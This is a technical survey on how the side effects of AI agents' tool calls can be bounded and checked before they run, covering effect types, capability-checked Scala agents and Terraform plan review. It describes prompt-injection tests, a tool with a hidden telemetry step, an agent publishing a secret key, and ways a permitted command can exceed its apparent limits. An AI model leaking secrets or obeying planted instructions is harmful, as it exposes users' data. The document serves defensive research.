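# Declaring and verifying the side effects of AI agents' tool calls before execution

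## What a tool call changes and what it means to bound the change in advance

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs, shell commands and remote services that read files, send messages, query databases or move money. A call can make changes that the user never asked for, and some, such as sending an email or leaking a password, cannot be undone. Researchers and engineers therefore want to establish, before a call runs, what it may change. Programmers have long wanted to know the same about ordinary code, but an agent picks its tools as it works, from a list that somebody else wrote, and usually cannot see the code behind them.

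Bounding a tool call's changes in advance matters more as agents do more than look things up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public agent tools by whether they read data, reason over it or act on an outside environment. Among the tools with download records, those that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads count installations, and Stein credits each installation of a package to every tool in it, so the share reflects what developers set up and is weak evidence of how often agents changed anything.

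### From the model to the tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, consisting of a tool's name and a set of arguments, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the conversation. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls that software the interpreter. It is an ordinary deterministic program inside the client application, such as a coding assistant. The interpreter reads the request and contacts the tool server, the program that hosts the tool's code. The tool server may be a process on the user's own machine or a service on somebody else's. The interpreter then appends the server's answer to the model's input and runs the model again. One user prompt may take many such rounds.

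Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A client application first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. The MCP specification requires each definition to contain a name and a schema that lists the tool's parameters and their types. A plain-language description is optional, and so are annotations, which are short labels that can mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive, according to a March 2026 post on the MCP blog. To run a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the name and the arguments. The sample request in a July 2026 post on the same blog calls a tool named `search` with one argument, the query "otters", and includes some details about the client. Neither the tool's definition nor the call request contains the tool's code or a required field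 for its effects.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool as a pair (D, C), where D is the name, schema and description, and C is the code. The model chooses a tool based on D, and then C runs.

The user often can't judge a call's effects any better than the model can. The MCP specification advises clients to show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, but *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% hold a call until someone approves it. Even a user who gets the prompt sees only the inputs, which the model wrote from a description the user could also have read, and not the tool's code.

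A tool is *opaque* when the caller cannot inspect its code, or cannot confirm that the code it can see is the code that will run. A proprietary service is opaque because outsiders cannot read its code. An open-source server on somebody else's machine is also opaque, because the operator may be running a different version from the published one.

### A file tool that also reports usage

Adam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small tool called `write_file`. Its description is "Writes `content` to file at `path`", and `path` and `content` are its two arguments. In outline, the code does this:

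```
write_file(path, content):
    send the metrics server the tool's name and the length of content
    open the file at path, discarding whatever it held
    put content into the file
```

The description omits the first step, which Adam and colleagues planted in a real open-source server for coding assistants and modelled on a data leak in the agent software OpenClaw. Undisclosed steps also occur in tools that researchers haven't altered. Shi and colleagues found one whose developers say it converts PDF files locally, although its code uploads each file to an outside service.

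Suppose the model requests `write_file` with the path `tests/test_a.py` and the content `assert True`.

| Effect | Can someone who sees only the description and the arguments foresee it? |
| --- | --- |
| `tests/test_a.py` now holds `assert True` | Yes |
| Whatever the file held before is gone | Only by checking the disk as well |
| The metrics server receives the tool's name and the number 11 | No |

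An observer learns very little from the number 11. But over months of work on a secret codebase, the owner might want to keep private a log of when an assistant writes files and how large they are. A failed call can also have effects, because of the order of the steps. If the directory `tests` does not exist, the write fails and the model gets an error message, but the metrics have already gone out.

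An *effect* is any change or disclosure that a call causes outside its own computation. Some researchers use a narrower definition because a program can measure it. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that call functions, takes snapshots of the state before and after a call and derives the call's effect from the difference. That works in a simulator, which holds the whole state. On a real machine, snapshots of the disk would show the new test file but miss the metrics message, because the message went to another computer. *Agent-Native by Design* (2026), which describes a programming language for agent applications, avoids this gap by separately recording the locations each piece of code may read, the locations it may write, and a flag for contact with external applications. An account of effects should include reads, even though reading changes nothing, because a later step can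 send out what an earlier one read.

### Sound bounds and precise ones

Let W(t, a, s) be the set of changes that tool t makes when a client calls it with arguments a while the world is in state s. Disclosures count as changes. The state has to appear in the notation because the same request does different things on different days. For the call above:

- if `tests` exists and the file does not, W contains a new file and a message;
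- if the file already exists, W contains a replaced file and a message;
- if `tests` does not exist, W contains only the message.

A bound B is a set of possible changes that someone fixes before the call runs. It is *sound* if

W(t, a, s) ⊆ B for every state s that may hold when the call executes.

It is *precise* to the extent that it adds little to what the call would really do in one or another of those states.

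The idea of bounding a program's effects before it runs comes from program analysis. *In Defense of Soundiness* explains that a sound analysis models every possible execution of a program and, to stay tractable, also models some behaviour that never occurs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this idea to the scripts inside "skills", packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. For a script p with real effects E(p), the proposed method computes a set Ê(p) ⊇ E(p) without running p, then checks that Ê(p) stays within the capabilities listed in the skill's manifest.

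Let P be the set of changes that the user permits. If B is sound and B ⊆ P, then W ⊆ P as well, and the call can go ahead without anyone knowing which state holds or which branch the code will take. If B includes changes outside P, the call may be harmful or the bound may be loose, and nobody can tell which from B alone. A cautious system refuses the call either way, so imprecise bounds block some useful work.

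Two bounds take no effort at all. "Anything may change" is sound for every tool, and it rules out nothing, so a policy that forbids even one thing has to refuse every call. "Nothing changes" would satisfy any policy, and for `write_file` it is false in all three states listed above. (For some tools it is exactly right. The server that Adam and colleagues used also has a tool named `workflow`, which generates a plan and touches nothing outside itself.)

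The description of `write_file` looks like a better candidate for a bound because it would limit the call to one file, but the metrics message falls outside that limit. Shi and colleagues write this kind of failure as Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim, meaning that the code produces some effects that the description does not disclose.

A useful bound for `write_file` can be coarse. For example, it can state that the tool may write to the file system and may send something computed from `content` over the network. Adam and colleagues call such a summary a *synopsis*, and theirs takes three lines, each linking an input to a kind of effect. The synopsis holds for every path, content and state. It is enough to justify blocking the tool for a user who forbids network traffic. It is too loose for a user whose rule is "write only inside my project folder", because it doesn't restrict where the tool writes.

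A tighter bound uses the call's arguments. The *footprint* of a call is the set of resources it may read or write. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) express footprints as patterns with slots for arguments. For example, a calendar tool, `update_event`, reads and writes `event:{event_id}`. In the same style, `write_file` would write `file:{path}` and send one message to the metrics server. Once the model has chosen a path, the interpreter can fill the slot, and anyone can compare `file:tests/test_a.py` with the project-folder rule before the call runs. When an argument is still unknown, they put a wildcard in its place, so the file part of the bound becomes `file:*`, which is as loose as the synopsis.

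The tighter bound also depends on an assumption that isn't needed for the synopsis. `tests/test_a.py` might be a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another file. Opening it for writing would then alter that other file, which could be the user's shell configuration. So "only the file at this path" is sound only if somebody has ruled out states in which the path leads through such a link. More precise bounds often depend on assumptions about s in this way.

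With an opaque tool, the difficulty starts earlier because the caller has no code from which to work out W. The compiler in *Agent-Native by Design* has the same problem when a program calls a function whose body it cannot analyse. It can accept a declaration of the function's effects without checking it, or, if nobody has supplied one, it records the effects as unknown. An unchecked declaration may be false, and recording the effects as unknown means the call could change anything.

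### What a tool may do, what a call will do, and what the user allows

Another scenario from Adam and colleagues helps distinguish three questions about a tool call that people often confuse. A developer asks an agent to copy a configuration file named `.env` into a new project, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file holds a harmless debugging setting in one variant and a secret key to a cloud service in the other. In the second variant, Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku publish the key.

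In both variants, the publishing tool can send files from the project to a remote server. What this particular call will do depends on what earlier calls put in the folder, so the same command, `git push`, discloses a secret in only one variant. Whether the call is permitted is a separate question. The user asked for publication but would certainly object to publishing the key.

A general bound on the tool must cover W for all arguments and all states. A bound on the call fixes the arguments and narrows the states to those that may hold at the time of the call. Permission depends on a comparison with P, which can change while the tool stays the same. *Cordon* (2026), a design for grouping agents' tool calls into transactions, separates the side effect from the conditions on it: the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. It evaluates those conditions when the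 effect becomes durable or visible to outsiders. The metrics message from `write_file` might therefore be acceptable in an open-source project and a violation an hour later in a confidential one, even though the code and the bound are the same.

Mixing the questions up causes practical problems. "Destructive" is a label for a tool in general. An application that blocks every tool with that label turns a fact about tools into a rule about permission, and it will block a deletion that the user just requested. Approval prompts have the opposite weakness, because the user must decide whether to give permission with little information about what the call will do. The labels are also not purely factual. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive, alongside deleting a calendar event, because the recipients have read the message.

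A bound describes what a tool call could change, and someone else decides whether to allow it. Adam and colleagues therefore take the user's policy as given and focus on the information any policy needs before it can be applied to a call.

### Where a bound could come from

Engineers and researchers favor four main approaches to bounding a tool call's changes, or doing without a bound, and each has different requirements. With effect types, a compiler records what each piece of code may do and rejects code that exceeds its allowance, so tools must be written in a language that has such types. With plan inspection, someone reviews a list of intended changes first, so the tool must be able to work out its changes without making them and then keep to the list. Code analysis computes a bound from the program text, but it can produce what *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* calls false alarms,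 warnings about executions that never happen. It requires the code and some assurance that this is the code that will run. Confinement runs the tool inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary, which requires control over the machine but no source code.

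## The case for effect types

Supporters of effect types want agents to write their actions as short programs in a language with such types, so that the compiler can check each program before it runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, argue that this removes the need to trust the model. The check gives the same result whether the code came from a careful engineer or from a model that an attacker has manipulated. It also covers every input, not just the ones somebody tested. They concede that full formal specifications could guarantee more, but say that people rarely have precise ones.

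### A type and an effect for every expression

The approach goes back to Lucassen's doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), and Lucassen and Gifford's *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988). Lucassen wanted compilers to know the side effects of each part of a program, partly so that they could run independent parts at the same time. Existing methods relied on a call graph, a map of which procedures call which others. A compiler can't in general compute that map exactly in advance if the program can pass procedures as values. Lucassen proposed that programmers state the effects at certain points and the compiler infer the rest and check everything, so that effects are verified rather than estimated. Agents' programs have the same problem because they often pass one function to another, for example to process every file in a folder.

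In such a system every expression has a type, which describes the value it returns, and an effect, which describes the changes it may make. The basic judgement is

e : T ! E

which means "expression e has type T and effect E". Lucassen's effects name regions of a program's memory. For tools, coarser labels are more useful, such as `fs` for the file system and `net` for the network. The expression `2 + 3` has type `Int` and the empty effect {}, while an expression that reads a text file has type `String` and effect {fs}.

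A function does nothing until something calls it, so its type has to carry the effect of its body for later. `A ->L B` is the type of a function that takes an A, returns a B and may have the effects in L when it runs. Two rules show how effects add up:

```
Function application
  if    f : A ->L B ! E1    and    a : A ! E2
  then  f(a) : B ! E1 ∪ E2 ∪ L

Conditional
  if    c : Boolean ! E0    and    p : T ! E1    and    q : T ! E2
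  then  (if c then p else q) : T ! E0 ∪ E1 ∪ E2
```

A function call can have effects from working out which function to call, computing the argument, and running the function's body. A conditional runs only one of its branches, but the compiler can't determine which, so it counts the effects of both.

Combining effects by union discards their order. *A Generic Approach to Flow-Sensitive Polymorphic Effects* (2017) gives Java's checked exceptions as the best-known example of an effect system. Here too, the compiler tracks which exceptions a method may throw but not which would come first.

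Under a soundness theorem for such a system, if the compiler derives e : T ! E, then no run of e has an effect outside E, whatever the starting state. For a tool written as a function, the set L in its type is therefore a sound bound on its effects for all arguments and all states. Leijen (2013), in *Koka*, shows a similar property for the language of the same name, where code typed without the exception effect never throws an unhandled exception. But someone must first declare that the primitive operation `send` uses the network, because the rules only pass that effect on to the code that uses `send`.

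Here is `write_file`, the tool with the undisclosed metrics message, with the effect of each step on the right:

```
write_file(path, content):
    send(metrics_server, "write_file", length(content))   ! {net}
    file = open(path)                                     ! {fs}
    put(file, content)                                    ! {fs}
```

A sequence of steps also has the union of the steps' effects, so the function's type is `(String, String) ->{net, fs} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. Suppose its developer declares the type `(String, String) ->{fs} Unit`, which matches the tool's description. The compiler finds `net` in the body but not in the declaration and rejects the program. Moving the message into a helper function, `log_usage`, doesn't hide the effect, because the helper's type includes `{net}` and the application rule adds it to the caller's effects.

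Putting the message behind a setting, as in `if telemetry_on then send(...)`, doesn't hide it either. The bound is less precise, though, because it includes `net` even for a user who has switched telemetry off. It also omits the path, the metrics server's address and the content of the message, so it gives about as much information as the three-line synopsis that Adam and colleagues proposed.

### Capabilities instead of labels

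Effect systems have been slow to reach mainstream languages. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way effects spread along chains of calls. For example, the standard function `map` applies another function to every item in a list, so it has whatever effects that function has. In a classical effect system, its signature needs an extra parameter for those effects, and so does the signature of every other function that takes a function. Compilers can do some of this work. Talpin and Jouvelot's *Polymorphic type region and effect inference* describes how to reconstruct types and effects automatically, but programmers still have to read the longer signatures.

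Scala 3, a general-purpose language, has an experimental feature called *capture checking* that replaces effect labels with capabilities. A capability is an ordinary program value, such as a file handle or a network connection, that code needs in order to access the resource and can't forge. Each type has a *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that its values may use. If `out` is a file handle, a function of type `String ->{out} Unit` takes a string and may use `out`. A function of type `A -> B` has an empty capture set and is *pure*, so it can't access anything outside itself. A function of type `A => B` may use any capability, and this shorthand lets `map` keep its original signature.

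Capture sets are still upper bounds, since a function may hold a capability and never use it, but they can be more precise than labels. The type of `write_file` would become `(String, String) ->{fs, metrics} Unit`, where `metrics` is one particular connection rather than the network in general.

*Classifying Capabilities* (Pham, Bračevac et al., 2026) gives a short example of a rejected program. The function `run` accepts only tasks of type `() ->{net} Unit`. The program passes it a task that reads a secret file and sends the contents over the network. The compiler rejects the program because the task uses `fs`, which isn't in `{net}`.

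Capabilities can also expire. A Scala library can create a file-system capability, pass it to a block of code and invalidate it when the block ends. If the block returns a function that would use the capability to read a file later, the compiler rejects the code, because the function's type would have to list the capability in its capture set and the capability has no name outside the block. An agent can therefore get access to a folder for one step of a task and lose it before the next.

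Ordinary Scala has features that let a program lose track of a capability, so agents have to write in a restricted form called *safe mode*. It has six rules:

- no unchecked type casts or pattern matches;
- no features from the language's module of unsafe capability operations;
- no annotations that switch off checks;
- no reflection, which looks up and runs code by name while the program is running;
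- capture checking always on, along with tracking of null values and of changes to mutable data;
- no global objects or functions unless they are safe themselves.

The mathematical support for this is solid but incomplete. Xu and colleagues proved the soundness of a small core language in Lean, a proof-checking language, after earlier attempts to track capabilities inside data structures had run into soundness bugs. Pham and colleagues extended the core and proved, also in Lean, that the capture set the type system computes for an expression includes every label the expression uses when it runs. Labels are one class of capabilities, tokens that let code jump out of a block, and the theorem doesn't model files or networks. Nobody has yet proved that safe mode's guarantees hold, which Odersky and colleagues list as further work.

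### TACIT: an agent that writes Scala

Odersky and colleagues built these ideas into TACIT, a tool server that any agent can use through the Model Context Protocol. The agent's tool call contains a snippet of Scala, which the compiler checks in safe mode. If the snippet passes, an interactive Scala session runs it and returns the output. Snippets can reach files, other programs and the network only through a small library in which every such operation requires a capability.

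The main aim is to keep secrets from the model. Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent uses a cloud model that may be compromised. An administrator marks certain folders as classified, and the library returns their files in a sealed container. A snippet can work on the contents only by passing a function to the container's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions and returns another sealed container. If the snippet prints a container, the user's terminal shows the contents, but the cloud model receives a row of asterisks. A second, trusted model on the user's side can read sealed text and return a sealed summary.

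The following snippet, adapted from the library's examples, passes the check:

```
requestFileSystem("/home/ana/shop") {
  access("/home/ana/shop/notes.txt").write("tests pass")
}
```

The first line requests a file-system capability for one folder. `access` uses the capability to produce a file handle, and `write` changes the file. Nothing that leaves the block still holds the capability, so the compiler accepts the snippet and the write runs.

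The next snippet writes to the same file, but the compiler rejects it:

```
requestFileSystem("/home/ana/shop") {
  val notes = access("/home/ana/shop/notes.txt")
  val key = readClassified("/home/ana/shop/secrets/key.txt")
  key.map { k => notes.write(k) }
}
```

The function in the last line of the block has type `String ->{notes} Unit` because it writes through the handle `notes`. `map` requires a pure function, so the compiler reports that `notes` can't go into an empty capture set. None of the snippet runs, including the line that reads the key. If the agent replaces `notes.write(k)` with `k.trim`, which only removes spaces, the snippet passes the check and the trimmed key stays sealed.

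To test the protection, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 user tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the agent will read. They added 11 tasks in which the user asks for the secrets directly or pretends to be someone entitled to them. They ran the resulting 131 trials twice for each model, once with the secrets in sealed containers and once with them in plain text.

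No secret reached the output of either model when sealed containers were used, while with plain text Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The containers didn't make the agents less useful on the user tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the tasks with containers and 83.3% with plain text, though the lower figure may partly reflect time limits and the model's tendency to stop and warn the user about an injection.

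The security score in these trials measures only leaks, so an agent that deleted the whole project without printing a secret would have counted as secure. Odersky and colleagues chose this measure because it matches the property that the sealed containers are meant to guarantee. But leaks are only part of what someone needs to know about before a call runs.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring unwanted changes. It used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which injected text is meant to make an agent take an action the attacker chose, in settings such as banking and travel booking. TACIT blocked all but one injection across four settings and two models. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel and then quoted reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation, which the benchmark's text matching counted as a successful attack.

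Most of this protection probably comes from the sealed containers as well. Functions that read emails, web pages or reviews return sealed text, so the planted instructions rarely reach the main model. The published signature of the banking function `sendMoney` takes a recipient, an amount, a subject and a date, and includes no capability. The agent's instructions also warn that side effects inside a `map` on sealed data happen immediately. This suggests that the type system didn't treat payments as effects in these tests.

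Odersky and colleagues also checked whether writing typed code makes agents perform worse. They tested agents on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and averaged 10 runs of each task. They also used SWE-bench Lite, in which agents fix 300 real software bugs.

| Model | Benchmark | Solved with ordinary tool calls | Solved with typed Scala |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
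| gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

On τ²-bench, 0.32% to 7.93% of snippets needed at least one retry after a compiler error, depending on the model and setting. Those snippets averaged fewer than 1.4 retries. The compiler checks a typical snippet in under a second.

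So models can write this kind of Scala, which wasn't obvious for an experimental feature with few examples to learn from. The τ²-bench results are much weaker evidence of how much restricting effects hurts performance. The recurring errors were ordinary Scala mistakes, such as mishandling null values or failing to escape the dollar sign in a price. The published signatures for these tests also show no capabilities. For example, `cancelReservation` takes a reservation number and returns a reservation. SWE-bench Lite is a better test because the agent's file and shell operations required capabilities. The gap there of 1.6 percentage points is five faults out of 300.

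### LACUNA: a program with holes for the model to fill

TACIT checks snippets from an agent outside the program. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) instead puts the model inside the program. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type T, and `task` describes in plain language what should go there. When execution reaches that point, a model writes the code, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had typed it there. The generated code may contain further `agent` calls, which the program handles the same way.

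The generated code can use only names that are visible at that point, so with capture checking on, the surrounding code determines the agent's permissions. A developer can provide a file handle in one phase of a task and a network connection in the next. Code generated in the first phase can read the file but can't send it anywhere, even if the agent follows a planted instruction to do so.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of generated code as a whole. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a program holds a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. The model writes code that subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the code because a sentence isn't a number, so the balance stays at 100. A language that checks types only at runtime would have subtracted the 50 before reaching the mistake.

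LACUNA's results are less favorable than TACIT's. The compiler passed about 400 tests of whether it accepts good snippets and rejects bad ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions, the best of three small models answered 27.1% correctly, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of that model's code. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This is a substantial loss, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's code in the retail setting, and 89% of the code from a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in the telecom setting.

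LACUNA and TACIT used different models and settings, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the difference in results. LACUNA requires more complicated programs that must combine earlier turns of the conversation with new tool results. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately chose small, cheap models, and stronger ones would probably do better. A rejected program is harmless however weak the model is, but a weak model may never write one the compiler accepts.

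On AgentDojo, LACUNA let through eight attacks in 1,898 trials. Zhao and colleagues note that the compiler doesn't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs. An agent that has to send email to do its job can send the wrong email without exceeding the bound.

### Where the guarantee stops

The compiler's guarantee covers the code that the agent writes. It assumes that everything underneath, including the compiler itself, the Scala runtime and TACIT's capability library, behaves as its types specify. Library developers can also mark a module that uses forbidden features as safe, for example when it keeps a cache that nobody outside can observe, and the compiler accepts the marking without checking it.

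This matters most for opaque tools, whose code the compiler can't see. TACIT's users can add typed wrappers for existing tool servers, including a remote version of `write_file`. The compiler can verify that the wrapper contacts the server, but it can't verify what the server does next, so any effects declared for the server are unenforced. If the wrapper's developer relies on the tool's description and leaves out the metrics message, the compiler can't detect the omission. It detected the message in the worked example only because it had the tool's code.

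External commands are a second gap. A snippet can request to run programs such as `git` or `python`, whose actions happen outside Scala. Odersky and colleagues accept that the guarantee is then only as strong as a list of permitted commands. They recommend permitting only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and the build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

That advice helps, but a short list can still permit a lot. One of the library's examples grants `python`, which can run any script. Even `sbt` runs the build instructions in the project folder, so an agent allowed to edit those instructions and start `sbt` can do far more than either permission appears to allow.

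TACIT also checks paths and hosts only at run time. A snippet's type records that it uses a file-system capability, but not which folder the capability covers or which files the snippet will open. If the snippet above tried to open `/home/ana/.bashrc`, it would compile and then fail with a security error at that line. The error would prevent the forbidden change but wouldn't undo earlier ones, so a snippet that changes three permitted files before attempting a forbidden one leaves those three changed. LACUNA's all-or-nothing property has the same limitation, since it covers only code that the compiler rejects.

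The capabilities in TACIT's library also don't distinguish reading from writing, so the handle that lets a snippet read a file also lets it overwrite or delete the file. A snippet that summarises a folder can therefore have exactly the same capture set as one that empties it. Pham and colleagues let developers sort capabilities into categories such as read-only and read-write, and a function's signature can then accept only capabilities in a given category. If TACIT's library made this distinction, the compiler could reject the snippet that empties the folder wherever the user had allowed only reading.

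The remaining objection is that effect types would be hard to adopt, because most agent frameworks use Python, which has no comparable checks. Odersky and colleagues reply that the extra work is modest and mostly done once. The shared library has about 1,000 lines of Scala. The typed interfaces for the airline and retail tests took a few hundred lines each, about as long as the tool schemas they replaced, and agents can draft such interfaces for people to review. Existing Scala code has also needed few changes. Xu and colleagues changed less than 5% of the roughly 30,000 lines in Scala's collections library to add capture checking, and Pham and colleagues report that capture checking now covers 81.7% of the standard library.

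Those figures are encouraging for code already in Scala. For other tools, the few hundred lines provide a typed interface, which lets the compiler check how an agent uses the tool. The compiler can check the tool's own effects only if somebody rewrites the tool in a language that tracks them, and the user of a proprietary service can't do that.

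## The case for plan inspection, as infrastructure tools practise it

Engineers who run servers and databases in the cloud often have to approve changes to services whose code they can't read. Many use tools that first compute a list of intended changes, known as a *plan*, and change nothing until someone accepts it. Supporters of plan inspection want agents to work through such tools. The user doesn't need the tool's source code. A plan can also be much more specific than an effect type, because it describes one operation in the current state. For example, it can name the database that the operation would delete.

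HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure tool Terraform, argues that an agent should write, test and explain the code for a change, while a separate platform computes the plan, checks it against the organisation's rules and applies it. HashiCorp says an agent's own testing isn't a control, because an agent can be confident in a change that is wrong but passes its own checks. The company sells a platform that does the independent checking, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument applies equally to free tools.

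### How Terraform computes a plan

Companies rent servers, databases and networks from cloud services such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). An engineer can create these one at a time, by clicking through a website or typing commands, but after a few years nobody may know exactly what exists or why. With *infrastructure as code*, engineers write text files that describe what should exist, and a program makes the cloud match the files. To remove a server, an engineer deletes its description, and the program determines that it must delete the server.

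HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* and HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* describe how Terraform does this:

1. A person or an agent writes a *configuration*, which describes each wanted object, or *resource*, and its settings.
2. Terraform opens its *state file*, a record of the resources it manages and of their settings after the last run. The state file links each name in the configuration to a real object, such as one particular database in the company's AWS account.
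3. Terraform refreshes this record. For each resource in the state file it calls a *provider*, a plug-in for one cloud service, and the provider reads the object's current settings.
4. Terraform merges the configuration with the refreshed record and passes the result to the provider, which returns the settings it expects the resource to have after the change.
5. Terraform collects the differences into a plan and displays it.
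6. If the user accepts the plan, Terraform applies it. The provider makes the changes through the cloud service, and Terraform saves the new settings for the next run.

The command `terraform plan` stops after step 5 and can save the plan to a file for `terraform apply` to carry out later. Without a saved plan, `terraform apply` computes a new one and prompts for approval.

The plan can only be as accurate as the refresh, which HashiCorp describes as "best effort". Some settings are write-only, so the provider can't read their current values, and a cloud service may have new features that an older provider doesn't check. Users can also skip the refresh to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect.

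### A request to encrypt a database

Suppose a small shop has one web server and one database. The owner asks an agent to move the server to a larger machine and to encrypt the database's storage. The agent edits two lines of the configuration, and Terraform prints a plan, shortened here:

```
  # aws_instance.web will be updated in-place
  ~   instance_type     = "t3.micro" -> "t3.small"

  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
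  -/+ storage_encrypted = false -> true    # forces replacement
  ~   address           = "shop.c9x1.example" -> (known after apply)

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The first entry is an ordinary update, and the second is a replacement. AWS can't encrypt the storage of an existing database, so the provider plans to delete the database and create an encrypted one, which will be empty. Neither the owner's request nor the agent's edit mentions a deletion. The last setting is the network address of the new database, which AWS will choose when it creates the database.

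Terraform can also write the plan in a form that other programs can read. In the format that HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* defines, the entry for the database looks roughly like this:

```
{ "address": "aws_db_instance.shop",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before":  { "storage_encrypted": false,
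                 "address": "shop.c9x1.example" },
    "after":   { "storage_encrypted": true },
    "after_unknown": { "address": true },
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]] } }
```

The format records a replacement as a deletion and a creation, in the order Terraform will perform them, rather than as a single "replace" action, so that a program looking for deletions only has to search for the word `delete`. The `replace_paths` field identifies the setting that forced the replacement.

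### A rule that blocks the replacement

A program can check this file before anyone applies the plan. Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that evaluates rules in a language called Rego, and its documentation includes a tutorial on Terraform plans. In the same style, a rule to protect the shop's data could be:

```
package shop.review
import rego.v1

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
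    rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
    "delete" in rc.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [rc.address])
}
```

The rule goes through every resource in the plan and adds a message to the set `deny` for each one that meets all the conditions. The web server fails the second condition. The database meets all of them, so `deny` contains "aws_db_instance.shop would be deleted", and the deployment system can refuse to continue. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's explanation of the change, or on anyone knowing which settings force a replacement.

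The tutorial's own policy instead gives each plan a score for its "blast radius" and approves plans that score below 30. Creating a server adds 1 point, creating a group of automatically scaled servers adds 10, and deleting such a group adds 100. The tutorial's first example creates one group and one server, so it scores 11 and passes. The second creates three groups and one server, so it scores 31 and fails.

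If the shop used this policy unchanged, the encryption plan would score 1 and pass. The policy has weights for only two types of resource, neither of them databases, so deleting the database adds nothing to the score. The tutorial also forbids changes to access permissions, but its rule matches only a resource type called exactly `aws_iam`. Terraform's AWS provider uses longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`, so the rule misses them. These gaps matter even in a teaching example because people copy teaching examples. More generally, a policy can still pass a plan that correctly lists a dangerous change. A rule that refuses every deletion except those on a list is safer than one that lists the deletions to refuse, though it will interrupt more routine work.

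### Unknown values and the provider's promise

The phrase "known after apply" marks an *unknown value*, a placeholder for something the provider can't predict yet. It stands for every value of the right type. The database's address is a piece of text, so the placeholder covers every possible text, including the old address. (Programs that analyse code use similar placeholders for values they can't compute.)

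A policy that ignores unknown values can approve a change it was meant to forbid. Suppose a rule forbids databases that anyone on the internet can reach by testing whether `after.publicly_accessible` is true. If that setting is still unknown, the plan omits it from `after`, so the rule doesn't apply and the plan passes. A cautious policy has a second rule that refuses the plan when `after_unknown` contains the setting.

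An unknown value can spread. If the configuration copies the database's address into a web server's settings, that setting is unknown too. Terraform therefore asks the provider to plan each resource twice. The first request comes before the user reviews anything, and the second comes during the apply step, when the database exists and Terraform can fill in its address. HashiCorp requires the two plans and the final result to agree. Let ⟦v⟧ be the set of values that an entry v in a plan allows:

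- if v is known, ⟦v⟧ = {v};
- if v is unknown and has type T, ⟦v⟧ is the set of all values of type T.

For each setting, the requirement is then

result ∈ ⟦final plan⟧ ⊆ ⟦initial plan⟧.

A value shown in the initial plan must stay exactly the same, while a placeholder may become any value of its type. If providers follow this requirement, the plan is a sound bound on each resource's settings. Providers could satisfy it trivially by marking everything as unknown, but HashiCorp mostly prevents this. Where the configuration gives a value, the provider must plan either that value or the existing one, and it may keep the existing one only if the two differ in ways that don't matter, such as extra spaces in structured text.

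Terraform enforces both halves of the requirement. Before changing a resource, it compares the initial and final plans for that resource, so a mismatch can prevent a change that the user didn't approve. After the provider has made the change, Terraform compares the result with the final plan. A mismatch at this stage produces an error, which HashiCorp gives as "Provider produced inconsistent result", but it is too late to prevent the change.

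In *Framework*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a developer describes getting this error while converting a provider for an identity-management product to HashiCorp's newer development kit. The configuration left a description field empty, the server filled in "JDBC", and Terraform reported a bug in the provider. The discrepancy was trivial, but it caused an error because the newer kit enforces the rules. Providers built with the older kit are exempt by default. According to HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors*, Terraform logs a warning for those providers and continues, and most users don't have logging switched on.

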